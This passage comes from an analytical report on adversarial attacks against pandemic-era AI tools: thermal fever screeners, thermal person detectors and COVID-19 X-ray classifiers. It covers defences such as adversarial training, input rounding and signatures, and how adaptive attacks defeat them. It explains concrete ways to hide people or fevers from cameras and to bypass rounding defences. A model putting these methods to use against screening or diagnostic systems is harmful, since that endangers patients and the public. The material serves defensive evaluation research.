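The clinical conditions were also better than those at most entrances. People waited indoors for at least 15 minutes, then sat alone 60 to 80 cm from the camera without glasses. Over 90% of those in the first study were 30 or younger. Zhou and colleagues say their results are probably a best case, and cite an airport study in which a similar whole-face reading detected 86% of fevers but correctly cleared only 71% of travellers without fever. Cold weather is one likely source of error. According to *Relative Stability of Regional Facial and Ocular Temperature Measurements in Healthy Individuals*, forehead readings at building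 entrances are too low when it is cooler outdoors, so a feverish visitor might pass without trying to evade screening.

Some sellers offered cameras for scanning whole crowds. In *Improper Use of Thermal Imaging Devices*, the FDA tells users to measure one person at a time, because nobody had shown that these systems were accurate for several people at once. According to IPVM's *FDA "Does Not Intend to Object" To Unapproved Fever Detection Cameras*, a trade-press article, the agency's pandemic policy also called for a measurement uncertainty of at most 0.5 °C and a second thermometer to confirm each alarm. The second thermometer should correct an attack that makes a healthy person look feverish within minutes, but it doesn't help when an attack hides a fever, because nobody takes a second reading without an alarm.

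### Where a trained model comes in

Thermal fever screening uses fixed arithmetic to get from measured radiation to an alarm, so an attacker who can edit the thermal image can change the result without computing a gradient. If the tool uses the highest facial temperature, raising one facial pixel above the threshold triggers an alarm, and lowering all the facial pixels that exceed it prevents one.

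A fever screener may use a trained model to find the face. Ma and colleagues came closest to attacking such a screener. Their cheek patches also stopped a camera's temperature sensor from taking a reading. They showed that an attack can prevent a measurement, but not that it can make a feverish person's temperature look normal. A gate that stays closed until it has a reading would still stop the wearer.

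A model may also determine where the temperature is measured. The system in *Free-Form Deformation Approach for Registration of Visible and Infrared Facial Images* finds the corners of the eyes in an ordinary photograph, transfers their positions to the thermal image and reads the highest temperature there. *Single-pixel infrared imaging thermometry maps human inner canthi temperature* describes a newer imaging method, tested on 39 volunteers, that also locates the eye corners with an ordinary camera. An attack on the photograph could therefore change the temperature reading without affecting the infrared camera.

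In the clinical data, average readings were 1.4 to 2.4 °C below oral temperature around the inner corners of the eyes and 1.6 to 2.8 °C below on the forehead. Moving the measuring point from the eye to the forehead could therefore lower a typical reading by up to 1.4 °C, more than twice the shift needed to hide the 38 °C fever. The risk is much smaller for a tool that uses the highest temperature on the whole face, as long as the area it searches still includes the eyes.

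A few experimental tools use a classifier trained to recognise illness from the pattern of warm and cool skin, rather than a fever threshold. An attacker could in principle use methods such as FGSM against a neural network of this kind, just as against an X-ray classifier.

### Hiding people from thermal cameras

No attack success rate is available for fever screening. Rahman's group did not list fever screening among its six applications in 2020. *The Heat is On* (Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier attacks on thermal cameras, but none of the attacks it describes targeted a fever screener. Most of them hide people from person detectors, much like the patches and clothes made for visible-light cameras.

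*HOTCOLD Block* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used warming and cooling patches worn on the body, which show up as light or dark blocks in a thermal image. *AdvDisplay* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2025) used a panel of 81 small elements that can each be heated or cooled. Both attacked YOLOv5 after training it further on thermal street images, and ran their digital tests on the same public collection. The table compares the optimised patterns with random ones of the same size. The last column gives the share of previously detected people that the detector then missed.

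| Pattern | Average precision (%) | People hidden (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Four patches, random | 83.7 | 17.8 |
| Four patches, random but not overlapping | 74.7 | 23.9 |
| Four patches, optimised (HOTCOLD Block) | 43.0 | 40.4 |
| Panel, random | 87.2 | 29.6 |
| Panel, optimised (AdvDisplay) | 41.2 | 48.2 |

(One sentence in the *AdvDisplay* paper has average precision falling *by* 41.2%, but its results show a fall *to* 41.2%.)

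More than half of each success rate could come simply from covering part of the body with something warm or cold. With seven larger patches, the optimised layout hid 89.9% of people and a random layout without overlaps hid 88.4%, so optimisation added only 1.5 percentage points.

The physical attacks worked better at close range. The patches hid the wearer in 95.7% of images at 1 m and 96.6% at 2 m, but in only 36.0% at 3 m and 31.0% at 4 m. These rates come from 112 images taken from eight videos, so each distance had few images and many of them must have looked alike. The panel hid the volunteer holding it in 96.1% of cases at 2 m and about 42% at 5 m. Both groups used a phone camera attachment that records only 160 by 120 pixels, and both blame this low resolution for the drop with distance. A sharper camera might extend the attacks' range, or it might help the detector more than the attacker.

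The results also depend on the detector. In digital tests of HOTCOLD Block on other detectors, success ranged from 49.4% on Faster R-CNN to 4.5% on DETR.

None of these attacks applies to a properly set up fever screener. Its camera is less than a metre from the person and the face fills most of the picture, so patches on the chest or a panel in front of the body would be largely out of view. Even if they were in view, preventing the system from detecting a person would not make it record a normal temperature. The attacks could matter for a camera that scans a crowd and measures only the people it detects, but the FDA advised against that use.

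### Heat sources that disturb the camera

Bhupathiraju and colleagues attacked the image processing inside thermal cameras with a $20 heat lamp that reached 240 °C. They tested three cameras meant for vehicles and drones, and found three weaknesses they could exploit without access to the camera's software or the detector.

The first is in equalization, the step that turns the sensor's thousands of raw levels into the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary picture. In some scenes the step becomes nearly linear, and the brightness of a pixel is then

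I_eq = α·(I − I_min)/(I_max − I_min)·255

where I is the pixel's raw value, I_min and I_max are the lowest and highest raw values in the image, and α was 0.83 for one of the cameras. Suppose a scene runs from 20 to 36 °C and contains skin at 34 °C. If raw values are proportional to temperature, the skin's brightness is 185. Adding a lamp at 240 °C raises I_max so much that the brightness falls to 13, and the person almost disappears into the background. That is a drop of 93%, close to the 91% that the researchers measured with the lamp 2 m from the camera.

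They added the measured effect digitally to a public set of street images and tested three detectors on them. The abstract reports a 50% drop in mean average precision for pedestrians, but some of the detailed results show larger drops. With a source at 150 °C, the scores fell to below 0.1, from 0.35 for YOLOv5, 0.30 for YOLOv8 and 0.73 for Faster R-CNN. YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 were therefore poor at finding pedestrians even without an attack.

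In driving tests at 40 km/h with a pedestrian standing beside the lamp, all three detectors missed the pedestrian every time with one camera and 93% to 100% of the time with another. With the third camera, which uses its own equalization method, they missed the pedestrian 43% to 78% of the time. The widely quoted 100% miss rate therefore depends on the camera as well as the attack.

A fever screener should largely avoid this problem if it reads temperatures before equalization, because it needs one absolute temperature rather than the contrast a self-driving car needs between a pedestrian and the street. In the example, the raw value of the skin still corresponds to 34 °C after the lamp appears, although the picture is almost black. The lamp could still interfere if the screener looked for faces in the equalized picture, because it might find no face to measure.

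The second weakness, in calibration, is more relevant to fever screening. Vehicle cameras regularly estimate an error for each pixel from recent images and subtract it from later ones. If a hot object is in view during calibration, the camera treats some of the object's heat as sensor error. After the object is gone, that part of the image looks too cold until the next calibration, which may be minutes away. Bhupathiraju's group used this to leave marks shaped like a person, which the detectors reported as pedestrians. At 40 km/h, the success rate was at least 91.8% with one camera, 83.6% with the second and 55.1% with the third. The paper's headline figure of 91% for false obstacles therefore appears to come from the most vulnerable camera.

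A mark like this could plausibly lower a temperature reading, and a blackbody would not necessarily correct it. Suppose the mark makes one area read 1 °C too low. A feverish person whose face appears there at a true 36.75 °C reads as 35.75 °C and passes. The blackbody, elsewhere in the image, still reads correctly, so the software makes no adjustment. If the mark covers the blackbody instead, the software adds 1 °C to every pixel, and a healthy person at 35.75 °C sets off the alarm.

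The 1 °C is an assumption, because Bhupathiraju and colleagues measured the marks in brightness levels and detection rates, not in degrees. According to their paper, fixed cameras more often calibrate with a shutter that closes in front of the sensor, so a hot object in the room should have little influence on the correction. The attacker would also have to keep a heat source in front of the camera for several seconds or longer, usually at close range, and someone at a staffed entrance would probably notice.

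The third weakness is that heat from a strong source reflects inside the lens and creates a fainter copy on the opposite side of the image. In a picture of 320 by 240 pixels, a lamp at position (60, 90) would produce a copy at about (260, 150). If the copy fell on a face, it could make the skin look warmer and cause a false alarm, but it could not hide a fever this way. The researchers tested these copies on only one camera. With the lamp standing still at 2 m, all three detectors mistook the copy for a pedestrian every time, but when the camera moved towards the lamp, the rates were 76%, 28% and 24%. An attack on a fixed fever camera would not have to cope with camera movement, but the lamp itself would appear in the picture as a very hot object.

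Bhupathiraju and colleagues also cite an experiment by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in which electromagnetic interference disrupted the data from a thermal sensor and caused numerical errors or a loss of service.

The calibration and lens attacks would be fairly easy to test on a real fever screener. In the laboratory, Mazdeyasna and Wang used one blackbody as the reference and a second as the target. Researchers could put the second blackbody in place of a face, run each attack and record the error in degrees. A reading about 0.6 °C too low would hide a typical 38 °C fever, while an error of 0.1 °C would be no larger than the effect of ordinary changes in the room.

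## Defences and how well they held

A thermal camera that calibrates behind a closed shutter is largely safe from hot objects in the room. Neural networks have no such simple fix, so researchers protecting pandemic tools either retrained the model on attacked images or processed each image before it reached the model. They reported large gains, but often against attacks that took no account of the defence, whereas a real attacker may learn about the defence and change the attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one designed with full knowledge of the finished defence, and argues that anyone proposing a defence must attempt such an attack on it.

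### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training makes the attack part of the training. Mądry and colleagues write its goal as

min_θ average( max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) )

where θ stands for the model's weights and the average runs over the training images. The inner step, the maximum, is an attack: with the weights fixed, the program looks for the perturbation δ within the size bound that raises the loss most. The outer step, the minimum, is ordinary training on the attacked image x + δ with its correct label y. The program repeats both steps for every batch of images and computes new perturbations each time, because the weights have changed.

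In the four-pixel model from the first section, the sizes of the weights (2, 1, 3 and 2) add up to 8, so with ε at 0.05 the inner step lowers the sum s by 0.40 for an infected patient. If pixel 2 hardly differs between infected and healthy people, the outer step can shrink its weight to zero with almost no loss of accuracy, and the attacker can then lower s by only 0.35. Shrinking the weight of a more informative pixel also weakens the attack, but the model then does worse on unaltered images. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) notes that adversarial training usually has this effect.

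Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so adversarial training approximates it with an attack such as PGD. Training with seven PGD steps takes roughly eight times as long as ordinary training. To check the approximation, Mądry's group ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of five images. The final losses were close together, which suggests that PGD is close to the strongest possible gradient attack.

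FGSM takes much less computation as the inner step, but training on it can fail to make the model robust. According to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), the model may become robust, or its loss may curve so sharply around each image that a single straight step no longer finds a damaging perturbation. The training loss is low in both cases. In experiments, even undefended models easily classified FGSM images made on models trained this way, so the training had mostly weakened the attack instead of making the model robust.

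### Retraining COVID-Net

Hirano and colleagues tried to protect the Small version of COVID-Net, which had a fooling rate of 87.4% under a universal perturbation at 2%. In each round, they computed ten universal perturbations and added one of them, chosen at random, to each image in a random half of the training set. They left the other half clean and trained the model for five more passes. Then they computed a new universal perturbation for the retrained model and tested the model against it.

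After five rounds, the fooling rate was 22.1%, or 51 of the 231 test images. The model classified nearly all the normal and COVID-19 images correctly but still misclassified 45% of the pneumonia images, which accounted for most of the remaining errors. Accuracy on clean images stayed at about 90%.

In a separate run against attacks towards COVID-19 at 1%, retraining reduced the success rate from 84.0% to 16.5%. This is close to the 13.4% that a perfect model would produce, since 31 of the 231 patients did have COVID-19. However, the rate also falls when a model misses real infections, and that may have happened here. The 16.5% corresponds to only 38 images, and the paper reports that these included 15 of the 100 pneumonia images. That leaves at most 23 COVID-19 labels for the 31 infected patients. If both figures are right, the retrained model missed at least eight infections under attack,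 although the paper describes its results on COVID-19 images as almost entirely correct.

This trial comes closer to an adaptive test than most because the attacker had the retrained model's weights, but the attacker kept to the same algorithm. PGD, which computes a separate perturbation for each image, would probably have fooled the retrained model on more than 22.1% of images. The trial also left out targeted attacks towards "normal", which could hide infections.

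Hirano and colleagues acknowledge that the model remained vulnerable and that the method needs a lot of computing. Five rounds required 50 universal perturbations for training and five for testing. Each perturbation could take up to 15 passes over 13,569 images, so the total could reach about 11 million gradient computations, not counting the retraining itself.

### Retraining the mask classifier

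Sheikh and Zafar's mask classifier was only 14.53% accurate under FGSM at an ε of 0.009. To defend it, they took a random subset of the training pictures (they lacked the memory to use them all), made several FGSM versions of each at different values of ε, and retrained the model on the clean and altered pictures together. The model was then about 92% accurate on altered pictures at every ε they tested. They also report that accuracy fell from 95.78% to 92.79% on the modified dataset, but that set mixes clean and altered pictures, so the drop does not measure the loss on clean pictures alone.

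The attacker in this test probably knew nothing about the defence. Sheikh and Zafar report that the retrained model did well on the images that had fooled the original, and their example uses the same altered image for both models. If they reused all the altered images, the 92% measures how well perturbations made on the old model transfer to the new one. An attacker with the new weights would compute a new gradient and might do far more damage.

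Even a new FGSM attack would be weak evidence, because training on FGSM images can make FGSM attacks fail without making the model robust. A model that stays at 92% under FGSM might still fail under PGD with the same ε. Sheikh and Zafar left BIM and JSMA for future work.

### Rounding the pixels

In *Fuzzy Unique Image Transformation*, Tripathi and Mishra (2020) converted every training and test image to a much coarser grey scale instead of training on attacked images. Their method uses fuzzy sets, to which a value can belong to any degree between 0 and 1. Each set covers a stretch of the grey scale, with a membership of 1 at its peak that falls evenly to 0 on both sides. The program replaces each pixel's value with the number of the set in which it has the highest membership.

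In one example, the program converts pixel values of 78 and 120 to 4 and 6. An attack raises the pixels to 81 and 123, but the program still converts them to the same numbers. All nine pixels in the example keep their converted values, although one has moved by 7 grey levels.

In the example, most of the membership peaks are 20 grey levels apart. The program keeps only the set's number and discards the membership, so the result is the same as ordinary rounding into bands about 20 levels wide. Tripathi and Mishra considered their fuzzy method more secure than plain rounding into bands of 32 levels, but the differences were mostly well under one percentage point. Under BIM, plain rounding did slightly better on ResNet-18 for X-rays (95.70% against 95.31%).

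Three networks were tested on 1,125 X-rays and 797 CT images. The table gives ResNet-18's percentage accuracy, with the X-rays divided into normal and diseased. The limits in grey levels assume that pixel values ran from 0 to 1.

| Attack | Limit (grey levels) | X-ray, no defence | X-ray, fuzzy | CT, no defence | CT, fuzzy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 97.28 | 96.81 | 89.19 | 88.31 |
| FGSM | 2 | 47.12 | 96.49 | 43.71 | 86.03 |
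| BIM | 8 | 9.17 | 95.31 | 8.12 | 85.21 |
| PGD | 76.5 | 54.34 | 96.54 | 48.19 | 86.12 |
| PGD, random start | 76.5 | 50.12 | 96.47 | 47.52 | 86.07 |
| C&W | none | 10.74 | 96.12 | 9.89 | 85.97 |
| DeepFool | none | 14.61 | 95.91 | 12.19 | 85.92 |

(The text of the paper gives 95.13% instead of 95.31% for BIM on X-rays.)

The PGD results are hard to believe. A change of 76.5 grey levels spans almost four bands, too much for rounding to hide, yet the defended model lost less than a third of a percentage point on X-rays. PGD also did much less damage to the undefended model than BIM, a nearly identical procedure with a limit on pixel changes about a tenth as large. It even did less damage than a single FGSM step of 2 grey levels. Something probably went wrong in the PGD runs, which could make the defence look better than it is.

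Tripathi and Mishra report no attack that takes the rounding into account. Such an attack would target pixels near the edge of a band. By their membership values, a pixel of 87 becomes 4 and a pixel of 88 becomes 5, so a change of one grey level moves the pixel a whole band. Suppose pixel values are spread evenly and the attacker may change each by 8 levels. About 8 pixels in 20 can then cross an edge in the direction the attacker wants, and each crossing counts as a change of 20 levels. The average change is 0.4 × 20 = 8 levels, the same as without rounding. Rounding therefore gives a simple linear model hardly any protection against an attacker who knows where the edges are.

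### How a defence can hide the gradient

Rounding stops ordinary gradient attacks. A tiny change to a pixel within one rounding band has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero, and FGSM and PGD leave the image unchanged. Damaging perturbations still exist within the bound, but these attacks can't find them. Researchers call this gradient masking. It can also happen by accident, and may be why Inception-v3's accuracy stopped falling in the 2021 FGSM experiment on chest images.

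Athalye and colleagues showed how to get round it. The attacker runs the image through the rounding step g and the network f as usual. When computing the gradient, the attacker treats the rounding as if it had left the image unchanged:

∇x f(g(x)) ≈ ∇x f(x), evaluated at g(x)

This gradient is slightly wrong, but it is accurate enough over many small steps. If a defence relies on random changes instead, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, much as designers of printed patches average over lighting and head positions.

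They tested these methods on nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. The table compares the percentage accuracy that the designers reported under attack with the accuracy under the new attacks. Image collections and perturbation bounds differ between rows.

| Defence | Designers' figure | After adaptive attack |
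|---|---|---|
| Best of five image transformations | over 60 | 0 |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8 | 0 |
| Cleaning images with a generative model | 46 | 9 |
| Coding pixels by thresholds | 50 | 0 |
| Threshold coding with adversarial training | 80 | 30 |
| PGD adversarial training alone | 46 | 47 |

Threshold coding is the defence most similar to the fuzzy transformation. It replaces each pixel with a list of yes-or-no values showing whether the pixel exceeds 0.1, 0.2 and so on. It did not measurably improve an ordinary network's robustness, and combining it with adversarial training worked less well than adversarial training alone. The designers had trained the combined model on a weak attack, which left it unprepared for a stronger one. PGD adversarial training held up, although its 47% accuracy means the attack still succeeded on more than half of the pictures.

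Some results can give hidden gradients away. Athalye's group list five signs:

- FGSM does more damage than an attack with many steps.
- An attack without the weights does more damage than one with them.
- An attack with no size limit fails on some images.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks do not.
- A larger ε does not raise the success rate.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can pass all five checks and still depend on hiding its gradient. Adaptive tests can also be too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried to attack them adaptively. They found no single strategy that worked on all thirteen, and concluded that such testing cannot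 be automated.

Hirano and colleagues' 2020 paper lists approaches that might help COVID-19 models, including a network built to make its own gradient useless. Such a network would very likely pass a test with FGSM, whether or not it was harder to fool.

### JPEG compression and noisy copies

In 2024, Sheikh and Zafar published a defence for chest-image models that combined adversarial training with JPEG compression. They used ResNet-50, VGG16 and Inception-v3 to sort X-rays and CT images into normal, pneumonia and COVID-19. Targeted FGSM, PGD and BIM attacks sharply reduced the models' performance. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, a study of malaria microscopy, cites that drop as one of several collapses in medical models. Sheikh and Zafar reported that, with the defence, the chest models kept high accuracy on attacked images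 and still diagnosed clean ones reliably.

JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of wave patterns. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, most coarsely for the finest detail, so the weakest fine patterns disappear. This removes part of an FGSM perturbation, which contains a lot of fine detail. Too much compression could also remove fine signs of disease.

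The standard forms of FGSM, PGD and BIM do not account for compression, so a good result against them is weak evidence of robustness to an attacker who does. Athalye and colleagues got round five image transformations, including JPEG compression, which they treated as if it did nothing. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* describes such transformations as surprisingly effective, but it bases that judgement on results against FGSM, DeepFool and C&W. The adversarial training in the 2024 system might still offer some protection against an attacker who had bypassed the JPEG step. Adaptive attacks on each part separately, and then on both together, would measure what each contributes.

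MedRDF, another defence tested on COVID-19 images, needs no retraining. According to *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning*, MedRDF makes many noisy copies of an image, has the model classify each one, and takes the majority vote as the diagnosis. It also gives a measure of how far to trust the result. The vote may add some real robustness, since a perturbation has to fool the model on most of the copies. An adaptive attacker would average the gradient over many noisy copies.

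### Results from 2025 and 2026

Adversarial training was still the standard defence for medical images in 2025. Neethunath and colleagues used the PGD version in their comparison of network designs. They considered it an open question whether convolutional networks, which build up an image from small patches, or transformers, which compare all its parts with one another, benefit more from this training. The October 2025 work on COVID-19 X-rays used FGSM images for retraining, so the model needs testing against a stronger attack before anyone can call it robust.

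*Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* adds that detectors and noise-removing filters offer no guarantee against perturbations they fail to detect or remove. The title of a 2025 paper on adversarial clothing, *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, points to a similar weakness in defences for person detectors.

Newer attacks also go outside the limits that adversarial training assumes. A model trained on changes of up to 8 grey levels has not been trained on larger ones, and Athalye and colleagues note that training under the L∞ bound gives only limited protection against changes measured in other ways. Pal and colleagues' 2026 diffusion attack rebuilds the whole X-ray, with no set limit (ε) on how far each pixel can change. Its images still scored 0.908 on SSIM, a measure of similarity on which identical images score 1.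 The researchers want robustness tests for medical models to include attacks of this kind. They reported no defence against it, and a model that withstands PGD would not necessarily withstand a rebuilt X-ray.

### Detection, signatures and human review

A hospital could leave the classifier unchanged and try to detect altered images before they reach it. *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, a study of cancer imaging, found that detectors recognised perturbations above a certain size with high accuracy but did worse on smaller ones. Smaller perturbations also affected the classifier less, which limits the harm from a missed image. But an attacker who knows about a detector can add its output to the loss and search for an image that fools both models. One detector that Athalye's group examined missed adversarial examples that the classifier mislabelled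 with very high confidence, even though the attack had not taken the detector into account.

False alarms are a second difficulty. If one X-ray in 10,000 has been altered and the detector wrongly flags 1% of clean images, staff will check about 100 clean X-rays for every altered one they catch.

A digital signature can reveal that an image was altered after it left the scanner, however small the visible change. The scanner would sign the pixel values and the patient's details with a secret key, as issuers did with vaccination certificates, and the diagnostic software would check the signature before resizing the image. Changing a single pixel in transit would make the check fail, whether the attacker used FGSM, a universal perturbation or a method not yet invented. A signature would not stop malicious software that alters the image before the scanner signs it, or a piece of lead on the detector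 that triggers a backdoor. Nor would it stop someone at a building entrance from fooling the software with a patterned mask, because the camera's image of the mask would be authentic.

The signature should stay outside the picture, because a watermark hidden in the pixels can itself cause errors, as the experiments in *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis* showed.

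Human review works against many of these attacks because a person can usually still read an altered image that fools a network. In the 2026 atelectasis test, the clinician could still read most of the diffusion images. Similarly, a guard at a door can see that a face is bare even if the software labels it masked. Review is weaker against a convincing forgery, which can also fool the doctor, and against a backdoor trigger that looks like an ordinary mark on the film. It also depends on a doctor seeing the image in time. If software decides which X-rays a doctor sees first, a patient wrongly labelled normal may wait for hours, and if it clears normal X-rays by itself, no doctor sees that patient's image.

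## What reviews of the models and records of real use show

A fooled model harms patients only if a hospital relies on it, and the imaging models published in 2020 were not ready for clinical use. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) searched for papers and preprints from 1 January to 3 October 2020 that described new models for diagnosing COVID-19 or predicting its course. Of the 2,212 they found, 415 remained after they read titles and abstracts, 319 after they read the full texts, and 61 after they dropped papers that did not document their methods well enough for others to repeat them (the 2021 journal version counts 62). They concluded that none of the models was of potential clinical use, because of flawed methods, biased data or both.

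| Finding | Papers |
|---|---|
| No test on data from another source | 29 of 37 deep-learning papers |
| No robustness or sensitivity analysis | 30 of 37 deep-learning papers |
| No confidence intervals | 23 of 37 deep-learning papers |
| High risk of bias in at least one respect | 54 of 61 |
| Code published | 13 of 61 |
| Code and trained weights published | 7 of 61 |

Robustness analysis covers much more than adversarial attacks, so most of these developers had not reported even milder tests. The last row matters for white-box attacks because, for most of the models, an attacker would have had to steal the weights or train a copy.

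Of the 215 deep-learning papers that failed the documentation check, 125 did not properly describe how they prepared their images. The same omission in the attack studies makes ε hard to interpret.

The data were often poor too. Sixteen of the 61 papers took their comparison images from a pneumonia dataset of children aged one to five, so a model could score well by telling adults from children. Anyone could upload images to many of the public collections. Developers also merged collections without noticing that they overlapped, which can put the same X-ray in both the training and the test set. Roberts and colleagues also warn that images taken from preprints lose resolution and probably over-represent severe or unusual cases. The 746 CT images used in the attacks by Pal, Gupta and colleagues and by Li and Liu came from preprints.

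Roberts and colleagues also criticize most papers for not stating the threshold, the score at which a model reports an infection. They want developers to choose it for a clinical purpose before the final test. The threshold also affects attack results. In the four-pixel example, FGSM lowered an infected patient's score from 0.55 to 0.45. A model with a threshold of 0.5 would then miss the infection, but a hospital that followed up every score above 0.3 would still catch it.

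The review covers published research up to October 2020, not commercial products. A good model could also fail the documentation check, and Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that they excluded several high-quality papers for this reason.

### Recognising the source instead of the disease

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined what such models had learned. They trained DenseNet-121 on data similar to those used for several well-known models, including COVID-Net. The 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 came from one US hospital, while the 408 with COVID-19 came from figures in scientific publications and from websites. A model could therefore separate infected from uninfected patients using what researchers call a shortcut, which here could be any consistent difference between the two sources, even one unrelated to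 the lungs.

They also trained models on a second dataset, in which both groups of images came from the same region of Spain, and tested each model on both datasets. AUROC was above 0.99 on new images from the dataset a model was trained on, but only 0.70 to 0.76 on the other. Guessing gives 0.5, so the models lost about half their advantage over guessing, or somewhat more.

Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted arrows, the edges of the image and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. To check that these features mattered, DeGrave's group edited individual X-rays. They reported the results as log odds, which the table converts to COVID-19 scores.

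| Edit | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Infected patient, side marker from an uninfected patient's X-ray | 0.99995 | 0.988 |
| Uninfected patient, side marker from an infected patient's X-ray | 0.000001 | 0.498 |
| Uninfected patient, shoulders moved to the top corners | 0.00001 | 0.008 |

Swapping one letter marker on an uninfected patient's image raised the COVID-19 score from one in a million to close to the 0.5 threshold for a diagnosis. When the group instead swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, only four had a greater effect on that image, and none did on the infected patient's. The marker therefore acts like a weak backdoor trigger, though no attacker planted it. However, none of the three edits changed the diagnosis at the 0.5 threshold, and these single examples don't show how often a marker determines the diagnosis.

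DeGrave and colleagues also trained an image generator to make uninfected patients' X-rays resemble infected ones, and the reverse. It changed the brightness of the lungs, as real disease would, but also added or removed markers and altered the borders. The classifiers reliably gave the altered images the opposite diagnosis.

Simpler networks lost just as much performance on the other dataset. *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays*, a Physics World news article on the study, reports that the group audited hundreds of models. Janizek said in the article that the choice of network had a limited effect, while better data had a large one. Attack studies that rank networks may therefore be comparing the less important factor.

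Testing a model at another hospital doesn't always expose a shortcut, because that hospital's images may contain the same one. Hospitals often X-ray very ill patients from front to back, since they can't stand for the usual back-to-front view. In the Spanish dataset, 58% of infected patients' images were front-to-back views, compared with about 5% of other patients' images. A program that recognised only the view would reach an AUROC of 0.77 on those images.

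The problem continued after the pandemic. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) describes shortcuts as a major reason for the lack of clinically usable models and adds that more data does not necessarily help.

### How shortcuts distort attack results

If the model that researchers attacked had learned a shortcut, the attack's success rate may be a poor guide to how a sound model would fare. In the four-pixel example, the model gave an infected patient a sum s of 0.2, and FGSM with ε at 0.05 lowered the sum by 0.40, enough to hide the infection. A fifth pixel could show a marker that is white (1) in every infected patient's image in the collection and black (0) in all the others. If training gives this pixel a weight of 6 and lowers the model's constant by 3, the infected patient's sum rises to 3.2. The same attack now lowers it by 0.70, to 2.5, so the model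 still detects the infection and looks far more robust than before. At a hospital that doesn't use the marker, the patient's sum is −2.8, and the model misses the infection even without an attack.

A fainter shortcut could have the opposite effect. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts in COVID-19 chest x-ray data sets* (2023) describes test models that each detect one kind of shortcut. The models detected differences in sharpness and contrast between images with and without COVID-19 in COVIDx, the collection made for COVID-Net, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. Small pixel changes can alter sharpness all over an image, which might explain why random noise alone made COVID-Net report COVID-19 more often. If so, part of the universal attack's success against COVID-Net came from that model's training images rather than from any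 general weakness of chest X-ray models.

Researchers could test this by training the same network once on COVIDx and once on a well-curated collection of the same size, then running the same attack on both versions with images from a third hospital. Without this comparison, it is unclear whether the published rates are too high or too low for a sound model.

### How good were the attack studies?

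*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 16 peer-reviewed attack studies from 2018 to 2021. All 16 used a single collection of chest X-rays, and nine attacked a single network design. Eleven considered only white-box attackers. Most used potentially strong attacks but ran them with few steps and small perturbations. Only two tested a strong defence.

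Nine studies also used only two classes, although a chest X-ray may show several diseases at once. Ghamizi and colleagues argue that this makes models look more robust than they are, because a model that can report several diseases is easier to attack. But they also cite an experiment in which vulnerability seemed to fall slightly as the number of classes rose from two to four, so this criticism is less well supported than the others.

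Five of the studies concern COVID-19, including one by Gongye and colleagues on ResNet-18. The table summarises how Ghamizi's group recorded them.

| Study | Classes | Attacker's access | Networks | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hirano and colleagues | 3 | White-box | COVID-Net | Adversarial retraining |
| Pal, Gupta and colleagues | 2 | White-box | VGG16, Inception-v3 | None |
| Gongye and colleagues | 3 | White-box | ResNet-18 | None |
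| Rahman and colleagues | 2 | White-box, black-box | ResNet-50 | None |
| Tripathi and Mishra | 3 | White-box | ResNet-18, VGG16 | Fuzzy transformation |

(The record isn't perfect: Tripathi and Mishra tested a third network and also used CT images.)

Ghamizi and colleagues recommend testing several networks on several datasets, giving attackers realistic access, using strong attacks that adapt to the defence, training robust models properly and choosing measures suited to medicine. None of the five studies comes close to meeting all of these recommendations. Only Rahman's group tried a black-box attack on chest X-rays. The review describes both defences in the table as weak or broken.

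To show that these choices matter, the group ran PGD on seven models that score 18 diseases. They drew 5,120 test images from each of three large collections, all from before the pandemic. Instead of ordinary accuracy they used k-accuracy:

k-accuracy = (number of diseases in both the model's top k and the true top k) / k

Suppose the correct top three diagnoses are pneumonia, effusion and atelectasis, in that order, and an attack changes the model's top three to mass, pneumonia and effusion. The 1-accuracy is 0 because the top diagnosis is wrong, but the 3-accuracy is 2/3. A doctor who reads the whole list would still see pneumonia.

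The choice of k changed which model looked best. With ε at one grey level and 25 steps, Ghamizi and colleagues found that a model trained on a US collection from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) kept the highest 1-accuracy, at 15.4% on average. This was about ten times that of a model trained on CheXpert, another US collection. At k = 3, a model trained on a mixture of collections did best, with 35.6%. The group concluded that mixing collections makes models less robust, but the result for k = 3 does not fit that conclusion.

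They say their results refute earlier claims that PGD succeeds on 100% of chest X-rays. That is literally true, but the most robust model still got the top diagnosis wrong about 85% of the time, and the average includes attacks computed on other models, and such attacks are usually weaker. When they raised ε from half a grey level to four, 1-accuracy also increased from 3.84% to 8.06%. A larger limit cannot make the best possible attack weaker, so PGD probably missed perturbations that would have worked. They suspect that 25 steps were too few. A better attack may remove some of the robustness they report.

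Their other proposal is to measure how implausible the wrong diagnosis is. They counted how often pairs of diseases occur together in the NIH collection and defined

risk = Σ r_j·p_j

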